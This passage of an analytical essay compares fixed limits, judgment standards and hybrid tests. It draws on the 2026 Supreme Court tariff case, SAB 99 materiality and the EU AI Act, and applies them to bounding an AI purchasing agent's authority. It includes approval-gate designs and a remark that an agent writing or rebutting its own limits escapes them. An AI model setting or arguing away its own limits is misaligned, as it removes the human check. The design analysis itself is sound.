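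Both justices accepted that the tariffs were major, so this split is not about size. In *West Virginia*, the justices did disagree about size. The majority looked at the change the agency sought, a cut in coal's share of electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030, and saw a restructuring of the energy market. Kagan, in dissent, compared the plan with what happened without it and called it moderate, because market forces alone had since brought the industry to the plan's nationwide emissions target.

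Kavanaugh also complained that the Court had treated like cases differently. In 2022 it upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a statute that did not mention vaccines, and he thought the tariffs had clearer authority. A supporter of multi-factor judgment could point out that the Court rejected another vaccine mandate that year, which covered 84 million Americans. The agency that issued it regulated workplace hazards, and the Court thought it had strayed into general public health. Multi-factor judgment can explain why the two mandates had different outcomes. But judges can usually find some difference between two cases, which was Scalia's complaint about "nine plus one" factors.

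### Whether a standard can become firmer

One reply is that standards become more predictable as people apply them. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that people tend to soften rules with exceptions when applying them, and to harden standards with precedents and sub-tests. He concluded that the two end up more alike than their wording suggests.

The justices now largely agree on which clues to consider under the major questions doctrine, but not on how much weight to give them. Justice Gorsuch listed four clues in 2022. Justice Kavanaugh, who disagreed with him on the result in 2026, treated the same four as settled and noted that Justice Barrett had also found them in the earlier cases.

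Multi-factor judgment takes many cases to settle into rules, and the major questions doctrine has had few. Gorod and colleagues count at most eleven Supreme Court decisions that used some version of it. They contrast this with a study that found more than 1,000 cases between 1983 and 2006 in which the Court considered an agency's interpretation of a statute. By contrast, a company with a hundred purchasing agents might face eleven borderline orders in a week. If its supervisors record their answers and follow them, the agents will soon know that ordinary paper at $520 is fine and that contracts without a right to cancel need approval. The company would then have rules based on real orders instead of one guess made in advance.

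Chen and Estreicher argue instead that courts can draw the line between major and other questions in a principled way, because the doctrine protects the principle behind the sliding scale, which is that Congress should make the important choices. A judge would then ask how much power the agency claims and how far Congress has constrained its use. The principle gives these factors a common purpose, which a bare list lacks, but it does not fix their weights. Two judges who accept it may still place the same statute at different points on the scale. Chen and Estreicher acknowledge that the doctrine's boundaries "remain undetermined".

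### Why AI developers favour judgment

Companies that train AI models face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. In it, the company grants that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It still generally prefers judgment, because the people who write rules fail to anticipate some situations, and rules can produce bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

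Anthropic's other reason is that training a model on a narrow rule might change its behaviour elsewhere, a concern with no close parallel in the legal debate. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this does not help the person. A model trained on that rule might learn more generally to protect itself instead of serving the user. If this is right, a badly fitting rule could do harm beyond the cases it covers. This is a hypothesis, and its force depends on how often models generalise in this way.

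The constitution also lists considerations for weighing possible harm, including how likely it is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. This resembles how *Basic* balances probability and magnitude. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic.

OpenAI took a similar position in the first version of its Model Spec (2024), the corresponding document for its models. It wrote that rules were unsuitable for many conflicts, such as how to discuss controversial topics, and used defaults that developers and users could change. In 2025, OpenAI added a passage on autonomous work, which says that an agent and its user should agree on acceptable side effects, including limits on time and money, and on when the agent must stop for approval. Users can therefore set numeric limits where they are able to.

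These arguments are about what a model should do when it has a choice, so they don't affect the case for enforcing a spending cap outside the model.

### The four orders without a fixed number

Suppose the company replaces its $500 limit with an instruction to ask before making any unreasonably large purchase, judged by its total cost, how unusual it is, and whether the company could cancel it.

- (a) The $520 order of paper goes ahead. It is larger than usual, but it is the usual product and the office will use it eventually.
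- (b) The three-year contract needs approval. The company cannot cancel it, and the total of $3,240 is more than 16 times the usual order. The agent has to look past the $90 payment to see this, but nobody has to have written a rule about contracts.
- (c) The twelve orders of $480 need approval, provided that the agent considers the week as a whole. When it should stop is less clear. One supervisor might expect a question before the second order and another before the fourth, while a weekly cap would stop the same order every time.
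- (d) The hospital's $520 order goes ahead, because it is a routine purchase and a tiny share of an ordinary week's spending. The hospital gets this answer without having to choose a better number.

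## The case for limiting kinds of action instead of size

A $500 limit and an instruction to avoid unreasonably large purchases both require the office agent to work out how large an order is. The company could remove that step by listing the kinds of action the agent may take instead. If the agent may buy supplies but may not sign contracts, a three-year contract needs approval whether it costs $90 or 90 cents a month.

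Courts have long limited the kinds of action that private agents can take. Justice Gorsuch collected examples in his concurrence in *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court's tariff case. In 1841 an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow on the owner's credit, even in an emergency. In 1870 a Missouri court held that an agent with authority to sell casks of whiskey could not also guarantee the buyer against a later seizure of the casks. In Gorsuch's account, neither result depended on the sum involved.

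### The tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president may then take economic measures, including steps to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but the statute does not mention tariffs.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the statute to impose two sets of tariffs. The first taxed most goods from Canada and Mexico at 25% and most goods from China at 10%. The second taxed imports from every trading partner at 10% or more. The president changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The tariffs raised more than $200 billion, according to Ronald Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

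Several small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the statute does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The justices split into three camps over the major questions doctrine:

- Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied partly on the doctrine. They held that a president who claims unlimited power over tariffs needs clear authorization from Congress. Gorsuch and Barrett still disagreed about how clear Congress has to be.
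- Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary, because an ordinary reading of the statute gave the same answer.
- Justice Kavanaugh, with Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He thought that Congress had clearly authorized tariffs, and that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs anyway.

### Different in kind

All six justices in the majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion about what kind of action a tariff is. The government had argued about degree instead. The statute lets the president "compel" imports at one extreme and "prohibit" them at the other. A tariff is milder than either, so the government reasoned that it must fall in between.

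Roberts replied that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in the statute. They take money from American importers for the Treasury, which makes them taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so it did not matter that a tariff is milder than a ban. Roberts added that the Securities and Exchange Commission may "regulate" the trading of securities, but even the government conceded that the agency may not tax it.

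Kagan supported the point by counting the powers in the statute's key sentence. Its nine verbs, such as "block" and "regulate", and eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer", combine to make 99 possible powers. None of the 98 powers other than the one in dispute raises revenue.

At oral argument, Kavanaugh had suggested that the challengers' theory had a "donut hole" because it would let the president shut down trade with a country but not charge a 1% tariff. The lawyer for the states answered that it was "a different kind of pastry", SCOTUSblog reported. Neal Katyal, who represented the businesses, cited the Boston Tea Party as evidence that the founders feared taxes in a way they did not fear embargoes, in remarks quoted by Education Week (2025).

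The argument about kind was enough to decide the case. Levin finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that he would have decided differently without the major questions doctrine. So six justices agreed on the result without settling their disagreement about whether size should matter.

### The narrower ruling below

The Federal Circuit's decision in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), which the Supreme Court affirmed, had struck down the same tariffs largely because of their size. Its majority held only that the statute did not allow these tariffs, which were "unbounded in scope, amount, and duration", and declined to decide whether the statute allows any tariffs at all.

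The Federal Circuit majority compared them with President Nixon's 1971 tariff, which an earlier court had upheld because it was temporary, applied to only some imports, and stayed within rates that Congress had set. The majority thought that even if Congress had meant to approve that ruling when it reused the older law's words, Congress had also approved those limits.

Four of the judges in the majority wrote separately to say that the statute allows no tariffs of any size. They pointed out that the verb "regulate" also applies to "withdrawal" and "holding". If regulating included taxing, the president could tax bank withdrawals or impose a wealth tax on foreign property holdings.

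The approaches lead to different results for a very small tariff:

| | The 2025 tariffs | A 1% tariff on one product |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Circuit majority | Unlawful | Undecided |
| Four concurring judges | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Supreme Court majority | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Supreme Court dissent | Lawful | Lawful in a declared emergency |

The Supreme Court held that the statute authorizes no tariffs, so the rate is irrelevant and the holding covers even a 1% tariff. The case did not involve a 1% tariff, and Gorsuch was describing past practice when he remarked that no earlier president had used the statute for a duty of "even one percent on one product from one country."

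The result would be less certain under the major questions doctrine. A 1% tariff on umbrellas does not have vast economic significance, but courts might still consider it major if they look at the breadth of the power behind it.

A limit on kinds of action is also harder to get around in small steps. If modest tariffs were lawful, a president could start at 1% and raise the rate a little at a time, and a court would have to decide which increase went too far. If no tariffs were allowed, even the initial 1% tariff would be unlawful.

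### Deny, allow and ask

Developers of AI agents use the same idea. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that checks each proposed action in three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through. Anything neither set covers goes to a person.

Suppose the company gives its office agent these lists:

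- **Deny:** deleting company records.
- **Allow:** ordering the usual supplies from approved suppliers.
- **Ask:** everything else, including signing contracts and publishing anything on the company's website.

The last list has no fixed contents, so the agent has to ask before doing something nobody thought of. A spending limit, by contrast, allows anything that costs no money, such as publishing a false statement.

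Software outside the model can often enforce such lists, just as it can enforce a spending cap. An agent usually calls one program to make a payment and another to delete a file, so the software can block calls to the deletion program without judging whether a deletion is wise.

Deny rules apply before allow rules, so if the company denies all deletions but allows the agent to do anything in a temporary folder, the agent still cannot delete its own temporary files.

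This design still depends partly on size. Huang and Zhou would sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The second test is about magnitude, so whoever writes the lists has to consider size even if the agent does not. Huang and Zhou also recommend a separate containment layer, including budget caps, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together.

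### Small forbidden acts and huge permitted ones

Kavanaugh thought it made little sense that a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a $1 tariff on them. Limits on kinds of action are over-inclusive in this way whenever a forbidden kind includes harmless actions.

One reply is that a harmless use can establish a dangerous power. Gorsuch warned that if the Supreme Court upheld these tariffs, a later president could declare a climate emergency and put tariffs on gas-powered cars. Congress would struggle to take the power back, because the president could veto the bill. That risk is a good reason to deny a president even a 1% tariff, but it matters less to a company, which can withdraw an agent's permission in a minute.

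A more serious problem is that a limit on kinds of action can allow very large actions. According to Kavanaugh, neither the challengers nor the majority disputed that the president may impose a total embargo on a country in an emergency. The United States imports more than $4 trillion of goods a year, by the Federal Circuit's figure, and an embargo on a major trading partner could do far more damage than a small tariff. The test that ruled out tariffs doesn't prevent such an embargo. Roberts declined to say how far the power to regulate imports extends, so a court facing an enormous embargo might have to return to the question of size. The office agent's lists have the same gap, since they allow a thousand orders of paper as well as one.

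Congress also combines limits on kind with other limits. Kagan noted that every statute that does give the president power over tariffs also restrains that power, by capping the rate, limiting the duration or requiring steps such as an investigation first. The president has since used other statutes to reimpose some of the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review, and opponents are challenging the reimposed tariffs in court too.

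### Disputes about what kind of action it is

People can disagree about what kind of action something is as much as about how large it is. In *Learning Resources*, both sides relied on the same dictionary definition of "regulate", which includes "control" and "adjust by rule". Kavanaugh thought tariffs plainly control imports, but Kagan saw nothing in the definition that naturally refers to taxing.

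Both sides also quoted the same 1824 opinion by Chief Justice Marshall. Roberts cited Marshall's description of the power to regulate commerce as "entirely distinct" from the power to tax. Kavanaugh cited the next page, where Marshall wrote that nobody disputed the right to regulate commerce "even by the imposition of duties".

Across the Supreme Court and the Federal Circuit, ten judges concluded that the statute allows no tariffs, and seven concluded that it allowed the tariffs at issue. The judges disagreed less about size, since even the dissenting justices accepted that the tariffs were major. A limit on kinds of action therefore moved the argument to a question that divided the judges more, although it produced a clear rule once the majority had answered that question.

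More disputes of this sort are likely. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) that challengers could now attack fees and penalties that agencies impose under a general power to "regulate". Fees can be hard to tell apart from tariffs. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld license fees on imported oil under a statute that lets the president "adjust" imports. Roberts distinguished that case partly because the older statute refers to duties.

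Applying Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs would require deciding which actions count as foreign affairs. Gorsuch asked whether it would cover rules on climate change or a pandemic, since both are global problems. Law professor Kristen Eichensehr concludes that the justices' competing theories leave the doctrine's role in future foreign affairs cases unsettled, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary of her essay, *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026).

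Sometimes the size of an action changes its kind. In another of Gorsuch's examples, the town of Cahaba, Alabama, had the power to license liquor sellers and charged $1,000 for a license. An Alabama court held in 1857 that a fee that high amounted to a ban, and the town's charter gave it no express power to ban liquor. The court had to judge the size of the fee to decide what kind of action the town had taken. A tariff could also change kind in principle, because one high enough to stop all imports raises no revenue and works like an embargo.

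Agents' actions can be similarly hard to classify. An agent that may not delete a file might overwrite it with a blank one, and a free trial that turns into a paid subscription could count as an order or a contract. Narrower categories would settle some of these cases, but Huang and Zhou warn that very narrow ones are hard to maintain, while broad ones block safe actions.

### The four orders under a list of kinds

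With the deny, allow and ask lists above, and no limit on price, the office agent gets these answers:

- (a) The $520 order of paper goes ahead, because it is an order of the usual supplies. If the company had put all spending on the ask list, the agent would have to ask about this order and about every ordinary $200 order too.
- (b) The three-year contract needs approval because it is a contract. The agent does not have to add up the payments or decide whether $3,240 is a lot. It would also have to ask about a contract for $1 a month.
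- (c) All twelve orders of $480 go ahead if they are for the usual supplies from approved suppliers. So would 1,200 of them, at a cost of $576,000.
- (d) The hospital's $520 order goes ahead, and the hospital can use the same lists as the small office without adjusting any number.

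## The case for combining a number with judgment

A list of permitted kinds lets the office agent buy any amount of paper, so a company that uses such a list will probably want a number as well. Many real limits combine a number with judgment. Their designers hope to make them as predictable as a rule and as accurate as a standard, but they have to decide which prevails when the number and the judgment conflict.

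### A number that starts the inquiry

Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that an error in a company's accounts is too small to matter if it changes earnings by less than 5%. The rule is a test of materiality, the same question the Supreme Court considered in *Basic* and *Matrixx*.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), or SAB 99, describes a company whose errors overstate its earnings by 4%, or two cents a share. No single item is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. In the staff's view, the percentage alone cannot justify that conclusion. SAB 99 accepts 5% as the basis for a "preliminary assumption" that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but calls this "only the beginning" of the analysis.

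The rest of the analysis covers factors that can make a small error material. The staff listed nine, including whether the error turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, or raises the managers' pay. Suppose the company in the example earned 50 cents a share and reported 52, when analysts had expected 51. Investors would care about the two-cent error because it hides the fact that the company missed the forecast.

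The SEC staff called for judgment because they worried that errors below the 5% rule of thumb could still matter. In practice, managers also use judgment to excuse errors above it. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (2019), studied companies' replies to 108 SEC letters that asked them to explain why an error was immaterial. About half of the replies disclosed that the error had changed earnings by at least 23.7% in some period, nearly five times the rule of thumb. The SEC challenged about 16% of the explanations and explicitly disputed the size of the error in only 6.4% of cases.

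The SEC is more likely to ask about difficult cases, so the letters are not a random sample. They still show that a company can exceed a presumptive number by a wide margin with little resistance from the SEC. Experts who discussed SAB 99 on its 25th anniversary nevertheless thought it had worked well, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024).

### A number that shifts the burden of proof

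The European Union's AI Act uses a number that is harder to override. The Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

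A provider whose model crosses that line has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but under the European Commission's *Article 52* it has to prove this. If its arguments are too weak, the classification stands.

The Commission can also designate a model below the line. It must consider seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include the size of the model and its training data, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people use it. The Act gives them no weights. The legislators explain in the European Commission's *Recital 111* that computation only approximates what a model can do, so the Commission also needs the power to make an "overall assessment".

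Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, 20% below the threshold, and signs up 12,000 business users in the EU. The presumption about training does not apply. But under a second presumption, in Annex XIII, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the EU market. This gives the Commission a reason to designate the model, although it settles only one of the seven criteria. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed a way to measure how many people a model reaches, which would give the Commission another number to consider when making its judgment.

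The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended the Act a few weeks earlier but left the threshold at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

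Outsiders may need judgment even to tell whether a model has crossed the line. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 33 public models were above 10²⁵ operations, and that 22 more were probably below but could not be ruled out. When developers do not publish enough detail, Epoch estimates the computation from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch checked the method on models with known figures, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. Providers have better information about their own models, which is one reason to require them to report.

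The Act classifies models, not individual actions. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, that does not require an agent running on it to ask before a large purchase, and the model's classification is the same whether the agent is buying paper or moving a million dollars. The Act's connection to agents is indirect. The European Commission notes that autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating a model that agents run on.

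A company would have trouble copying this design for its purchasing agent. It could presume that orders above $500 need approval, but let the agent argue that a particular order is harmless. If the manager has to assess the argument, the agent might as well have asked for approval. If the agent assesses its own argument, the $500 limit is only advice, by Schauer's test. A presumption that the delegate can rebut is most useful when one decision by the principal covers many later actions, as a model's classification does.

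### Several triggers joined by "or"

Another approach is to treat either the number or the judgment as enough reason to ask. The office agent might have to ask if it is unsure what the manager wants, if nobody could undo the action, or if the cost exceeds $500. It would then have to ask even about a cheap action that met one of the other two conditions.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask for approval if the trip is international, the fare rises by more than $200, or there is a visa risk. So it needs approval for a $210 increase on a domestic flight or a $40 increase on an international one. Ordinary software can check the fare and the destination, but someone has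 to judge whether there is a visa risk.

Each extra trigger stops more dangerous actions but also more harmless ones. Suppose three triggers work independently, and each stops 5% of harmless orders and misses half of the dangerous ones. Together they stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of the harmless orders, and miss 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous order does far more harm than an unnecessary question. But if a cautious company kept adding triggers until it had ten, the agent would stop for about 40% of harmless orders.

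Triggers joined by "or" also miss an action that is fairly large in every respect but exceeds no single limit, like the earlier $480 subscription, which was nonrefundable, lasted eleven months and came from a new supplier.

### Scores

A scoring formula can flag that subscription because it adds the factors together. Suppose the agent gives each order one point per $100 of its total price, one point per month of commitment, two points if the supplier is new, and two more if the company cannot get a refund. The agent must ask for approval if the total is above 6. The subscription scores 4.8 + 11 + 2 + 2, or 19.8, so it needs approval. A $520 order of the usual paper scores 5.2 and goes ahead.

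The formula leaves the agent no discretion, since any two people who apply it correctly will get the same total. If the company chooses the points badly, the agent will repeat the mistake on every order. The formula also ignores anything the company forgot to include, such as news that a supplier is under investigation for fraud, even if the agent has read it.

Payment companies have used scores for decades. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes how American Express automated some credit decisions in the 1980s with "if-then" rules. Criminals changed their methods faster than anyone could update such rules, so in the 1990s payment companies turned to neural networks, which learn patterns from past transactions and estimate the chance that a new one is fraudulent.

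A learned score is less useful as guidance than a short table of points. The company fixes the formula before the customer pays, so the score resembles a rule, but customers cannot calculate their own scores and may not find out why a payment failed. The score therefore lacks much of the predictability that Scalia and Kaplow wanted from rules, though the company may still treat like cases alike by using it.

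### Permission that must be clearer as the stakes rise

A score still creates a sharp cutoff, since an order with 6.1 points needs approval and one with 5.9 does not. A sliding scale avoids this by requiring clearer authority for larger actions. Gorsuch took this idea from *Entick v. Carrington*.

Ryan Doerfler defends a version of this for courts in *High-Stakes Interpretation* (2018). Judges often find a statute less clear when a great deal depends on the answer, and critics suspect them of inventing doubts to avoid results they dislike. Doerfler argues that the doubts can be honest, because calling a text clear is a claim to know what it means, and people need better evidence to know something when a mistake would do more harm. Philosophers illustrate this with someone who remembers that a bank was open on a recent Saturday. That memory is enough to say they know it will open this Saturday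 if they are only depositing some spare cash, but they ought to check if they will lose their house unless the deposit arrives.

In *West Virginia v. EPA*, this would mean that "best system of emission reduction" could be clear enough to let the agency require more efficient boilers, but not to shift the country's electricity away from coal. The demand for clarity would rise gradually, so a court would not need to decide exactly where "vast" begins. It would still need a default for cases of doubt, because high stakes can make judges less sure of both readings, and Doerfler's argument about knowledge does not by itself show that the agency should lose. The major questions doctrine supplies that default by requiring the agency to show that it has permission.

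Armesto and Kolb put the same idea into a formula for AI agents. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action a is inside the envelope if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a)).

The four conditions are that the agent has understood the task, is relying on acceptable evidence, is following a permitted procedure, and has the authority to act. R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. All four conditions must hold at once, so if they are independent and the agent is 99% sure of each, it is only about 96% sure of all four.

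Armesto and Kolb's proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments. They also do not specify the function α, so a company that adopted the formula would still have to decide how much confidence to require for actions of each size.

### When a question is worth its cost

One way to choose α is to compare the cost of asking with the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that the principal would object to an action, L the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the principal pays c and avoids the loss, assuming that the principal answers correctly. The agent should therefore ask when

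pL > c.

Dividing both sides by p gives a limit in dollars: the agent should ask when the possible loss exceeds c/p. If a question costs $5, the limit depends on the agent's doubt as follows:

| Chance that the principal would object | Ask if the possible loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $500 |
| 0.02 | $250 |
| 0.2 | $25 |
| 0.5 | $10 |

A fixed limit therefore suits only one level of doubt about whether the manager would approve an order. If a rejected order is a total loss, a $500 limit is right for orders that the manager would reject one time in a hundred, but twenty times too high for orders that the manager would reject one time in five.

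The same condition gives the confidence that Armesto and Kolb's formula requires. The agent may act alone if its confidence, 1 − p, is at least 1 − c/L. With c = $5, it must be at least 90% sure to risk $50, 99% sure to risk $500 and 99.9% sure to risk $5,000. Raising the possible loss from $499 to $501 raises the required confidence by only 0.004 of a percentage point, so the requirement does not jump at $500.

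L is the loss, which may be much less than the price. If the company can return a $520 printer for a $20 fee, L is about $20. L can also far exceed the price, as with a deleted database.

The calculation will be wrong if the agent's estimate of p is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of an objection is 0.02 when it is really 0.2. It will act without asking whenever the possible loss is up to $250, and at $250 the expected loss is $50, ten times the cost of asking. The estimate may also be unstable, since a language model can give different answers to identical prompts, as Davidovic and Tourpe point out. A fixed cap in the payment software does not depend on p, so a company could let the agent use the formula for small orders and keep the cap to limit losses when the estimate is wrong.

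### A separate command for every case

The condition pL > c gives every order its own limit. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predicted that much of the law would come to work in a similar way. Legislators would state a general goal, such as road safety. Machines would predict the effects of each possible action and issue exact instructions before people acted. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for that driver, road and weather. Casey and Niblett called these instructions microdirectives. They would fit each case as closely as a standard does, and people would know them in advance, as they know a rule.

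So far this has happened only in part. Fraud scoring comes close, because it turns the vague aim of stopping suspicious payments into an immediate answer for each payment. So does Armesto and Kolb's travel example, in which their proposed system would turn a request to rebook a trip into precise conditions for that trip, such as the $200 limit on the fare.

But in the designs for agents' payments that Davidovic and Tourpe describe, a language model plans the purchase and a separate layer enforces the limit by applying fixed rules that people have chosen, as with the Fireblocks controls. Developers such as Anthropic, by contrast, often give a model the standard itself and let it apply that standard without a precise command in between.

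Casey and Niblett mainly imagined machines that would tell people what the law required. When the delegate is an AI agent, the machine itself has to comply. If it also writes the command for each case, it sets the limits of its own authority, which is what Schauer thought rules should prevent. The company could have a separate system write the commands, but then that system's judgment would need checking too.

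### The costs of both

A combination can cost as much as a rule and a standard together. In the earlier example, a $500 limit cost $1,200 to set and saved $6 an order, so the company broke even after 200 orders. Suppose the agent still has to use judgment for the 10% of orders that are close to the limit. The average saving falls to $5.40, and the company breaks even after about 222 orders. If the agent has to consider every factor for every order, the limit saves nothing and the company never recovers the $1,200.

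The number therefore saves work only if it settles most cases by itself. The safe harbours in some corporate statutes do this, because falling on one side of the number decides the case. SAB 99 does not, since a company has to consider the other factors even when an error is below 5%. When the SEC asked the food company Sara Lee about errors that had reduced its 2009 earnings by $12 million, its answer was 13 pages long, according to Acito and colleagues.

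People may also start to treat a presumption as a rule, because they rarely have to explain following the number but must justify departing from it and take the blame if they are wrong. Acito and colleagues cite a study of the policy manuals of the eight largest audit firms, which found that six "expect, suggest, or require" auditors to use 5% of pre-tax income. The manuals set the limit for errors that auditors find at 50% to 90% of that figure, to leave room for errors they miss. Auditors who follow these manuals treat the SEC staff's "preliminary assumption" as something close to a rule.

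Yet the managers in the same study often exceeded 5%, so not everyone treated the number as a fixed limit. This is partly because earnings were unusually low in about half of the periods in which errors exceeded 5%, which made 5% of earnings a very small sum. Managers often gave this as their reason. Acito and colleagues considered 17% to 26% of those claims doubtful, but found no case in which the SEC had challenged one. An outsider who knew only the 5% figure could not have predicted how strict the auditors would be or how tolerant the SEC would be.

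### The four orders under a cost-based limit

Suppose the office agent asks whenever pL exceeds c, and each question costs the company $5. There is a 2% chance that the manager will object to an order of the usual paper, and returning unwanted paper costs 10% of its price.

- (a) The $520 order of paper goes ahead. The possible loss is $52, so the expected loss is $1.04. If the seller took no returns and the office had no use for the paper, the expected loss would be $10.40 and the agent should ask.
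- (b) The three-year contract needs approval. The company could lose the whole $3,240, so the agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the manager would agree.
- (c) The twelve orders of $480 all go ahead if the agent considers each one separately, because the expected loss on each is 96 cents. If it keeps a running total for the week, the possible loss reaches $96 with the second order, and the agent should ask if the chance of an objection is above about 5%. That seems likely, since the total is almost five times the usual order.
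- (d) The hospital's $520 order goes ahead for the same reason as (a). The manager of a hospital that spends $40,000 a week is even less likely to object, so the expected loss is probably below $1.04.

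## Whether size is absolute or relative to the ordinary scale of the delegation

People who agree that large actions need permission can still disagree about what makes an action large. If the limit scales with usual spending, a $520 order of paper counts as safer at a hospital than at an office, because the hospital usually spends more. A fixed limit of $500 ignores that difference and requires permission for both orders.

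### Large compared with what

Linguists class "large" and "expensive" as gradable adjectives, words for properties that come in degrees. To know whether such a word applies, a listener needs a comparison class, which is the group of things the speaker has in mind. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant, and nobody finds this puzzling, because people compare mice with other mice. In symbols, an action a is large when

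size(a) > s(C),

where C is the comparison class and s(C) is the size that counts as large within it.

The $520 order is 2.6 times the office agent's usual order. If the agent places one $200 order a week, $520 is also 5% of a year's spending. Two managers could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the order is large, because one compares it with the usual order and the other with the annual budget.

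A few gradable words need no comparison class because their scale has an endpoint. A cup is empty when it contains nothing, whatever other cups contain. A limit can also be set at an endpoint, as in "ask before spending any money," which works the same way for every company. But most principals want a limit somewhere above zero, where the scale has no natural stopping point.

Even an absolute limit compares an action with something, but the principal chooses the comparison once for everyone. For example, "vast economic significance" compares an action with the national economy, whichever agency takes it. Under a relative limit, the comparison depends on the delegate, so someone has to decide what to compare the action with and whether the delegate's own conduct can change that baseline.

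### Trillions against billions

Chief Justice Roberts used absolute figures in *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court's tariff case. The government had pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said the resulting trade agreements could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts wrote that these stakes "dwarf" those of earlier cases. The deficit figure is about nine times the $430 billion in the student debt case and 80 times the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case.

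These figures measure different things. The $4 trillion is an improvement in the government's finances, while the $15 trillion is the possible value of agreements with other countries. The $50 billion is what Congress set aside to help people pay rent, which the Court used as a stand-in for the cost of the eviction ban. The mismatch hardly matters when the gaps are this wide, but it would matter for an action near the threshold, because a lawyer could make the same policy look several times larger or smaller by choosing what to count.

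### Comparisons with the existing scheme

Other opinions compare an action with what the statute or the agency did before. The statute in the Supreme Court's *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1994) required telephone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission and let the Commission "modify" that requirement. The Commission made filing optional for every long-distance company except the dominant one, AT&T, which had 60% of the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rate Deals for MCI, Others Ruled Out*.

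Justice Scalia, writing for a five-to-three majority, held that "modify" means to change moderately. Removing the statute's central requirement for the other 40% of the market went too far. He compared the change with the scheme Congress had written, so the result did not depend on how many dollars were at stake.

*Utility Air* (2014) involved a much larger jump. The Clean Air Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the programme and the type of source. For ordinary pollutants, the sources above those thresholds are large industrial plants. But a school or an apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide just by heating its rooms.

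The EPA estimated the effect of applying the statute's numerical thresholds to greenhouse gases. Annual applications for one kind of permit would rise about a hundredfold, from about 800 to nearly 82,000, and the number of sources needing another kind would rise about 400-fold, from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, the EPA set a threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases, but the Court did not let the agency rewrite a number in the statute. The Court also refused to find a new power over millions of small sources without clear authorization.

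An absolute threshold can depend on an unwritten baseline. The 250-ton threshold worked as a limit on large plants only while mainly large plants emitted that much pollution.

Roberts made a relative comparison in the tariff case too. Earlier presidents had used other statutes to put tariffs on products such as car tires and washing machines, and he noted that none of those tariffs approached the 2025 tariffs in size or scope. President Nixon's 1971 tariff was nominally 10%, but exceptions brought the effective rate down to 4.8%, and it lasted less than five months. The 2025 tariffs on all trading partners started at 10%, and the government claimed the power to keep them for as long as the president chose.

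### Cases where the two readings disagree

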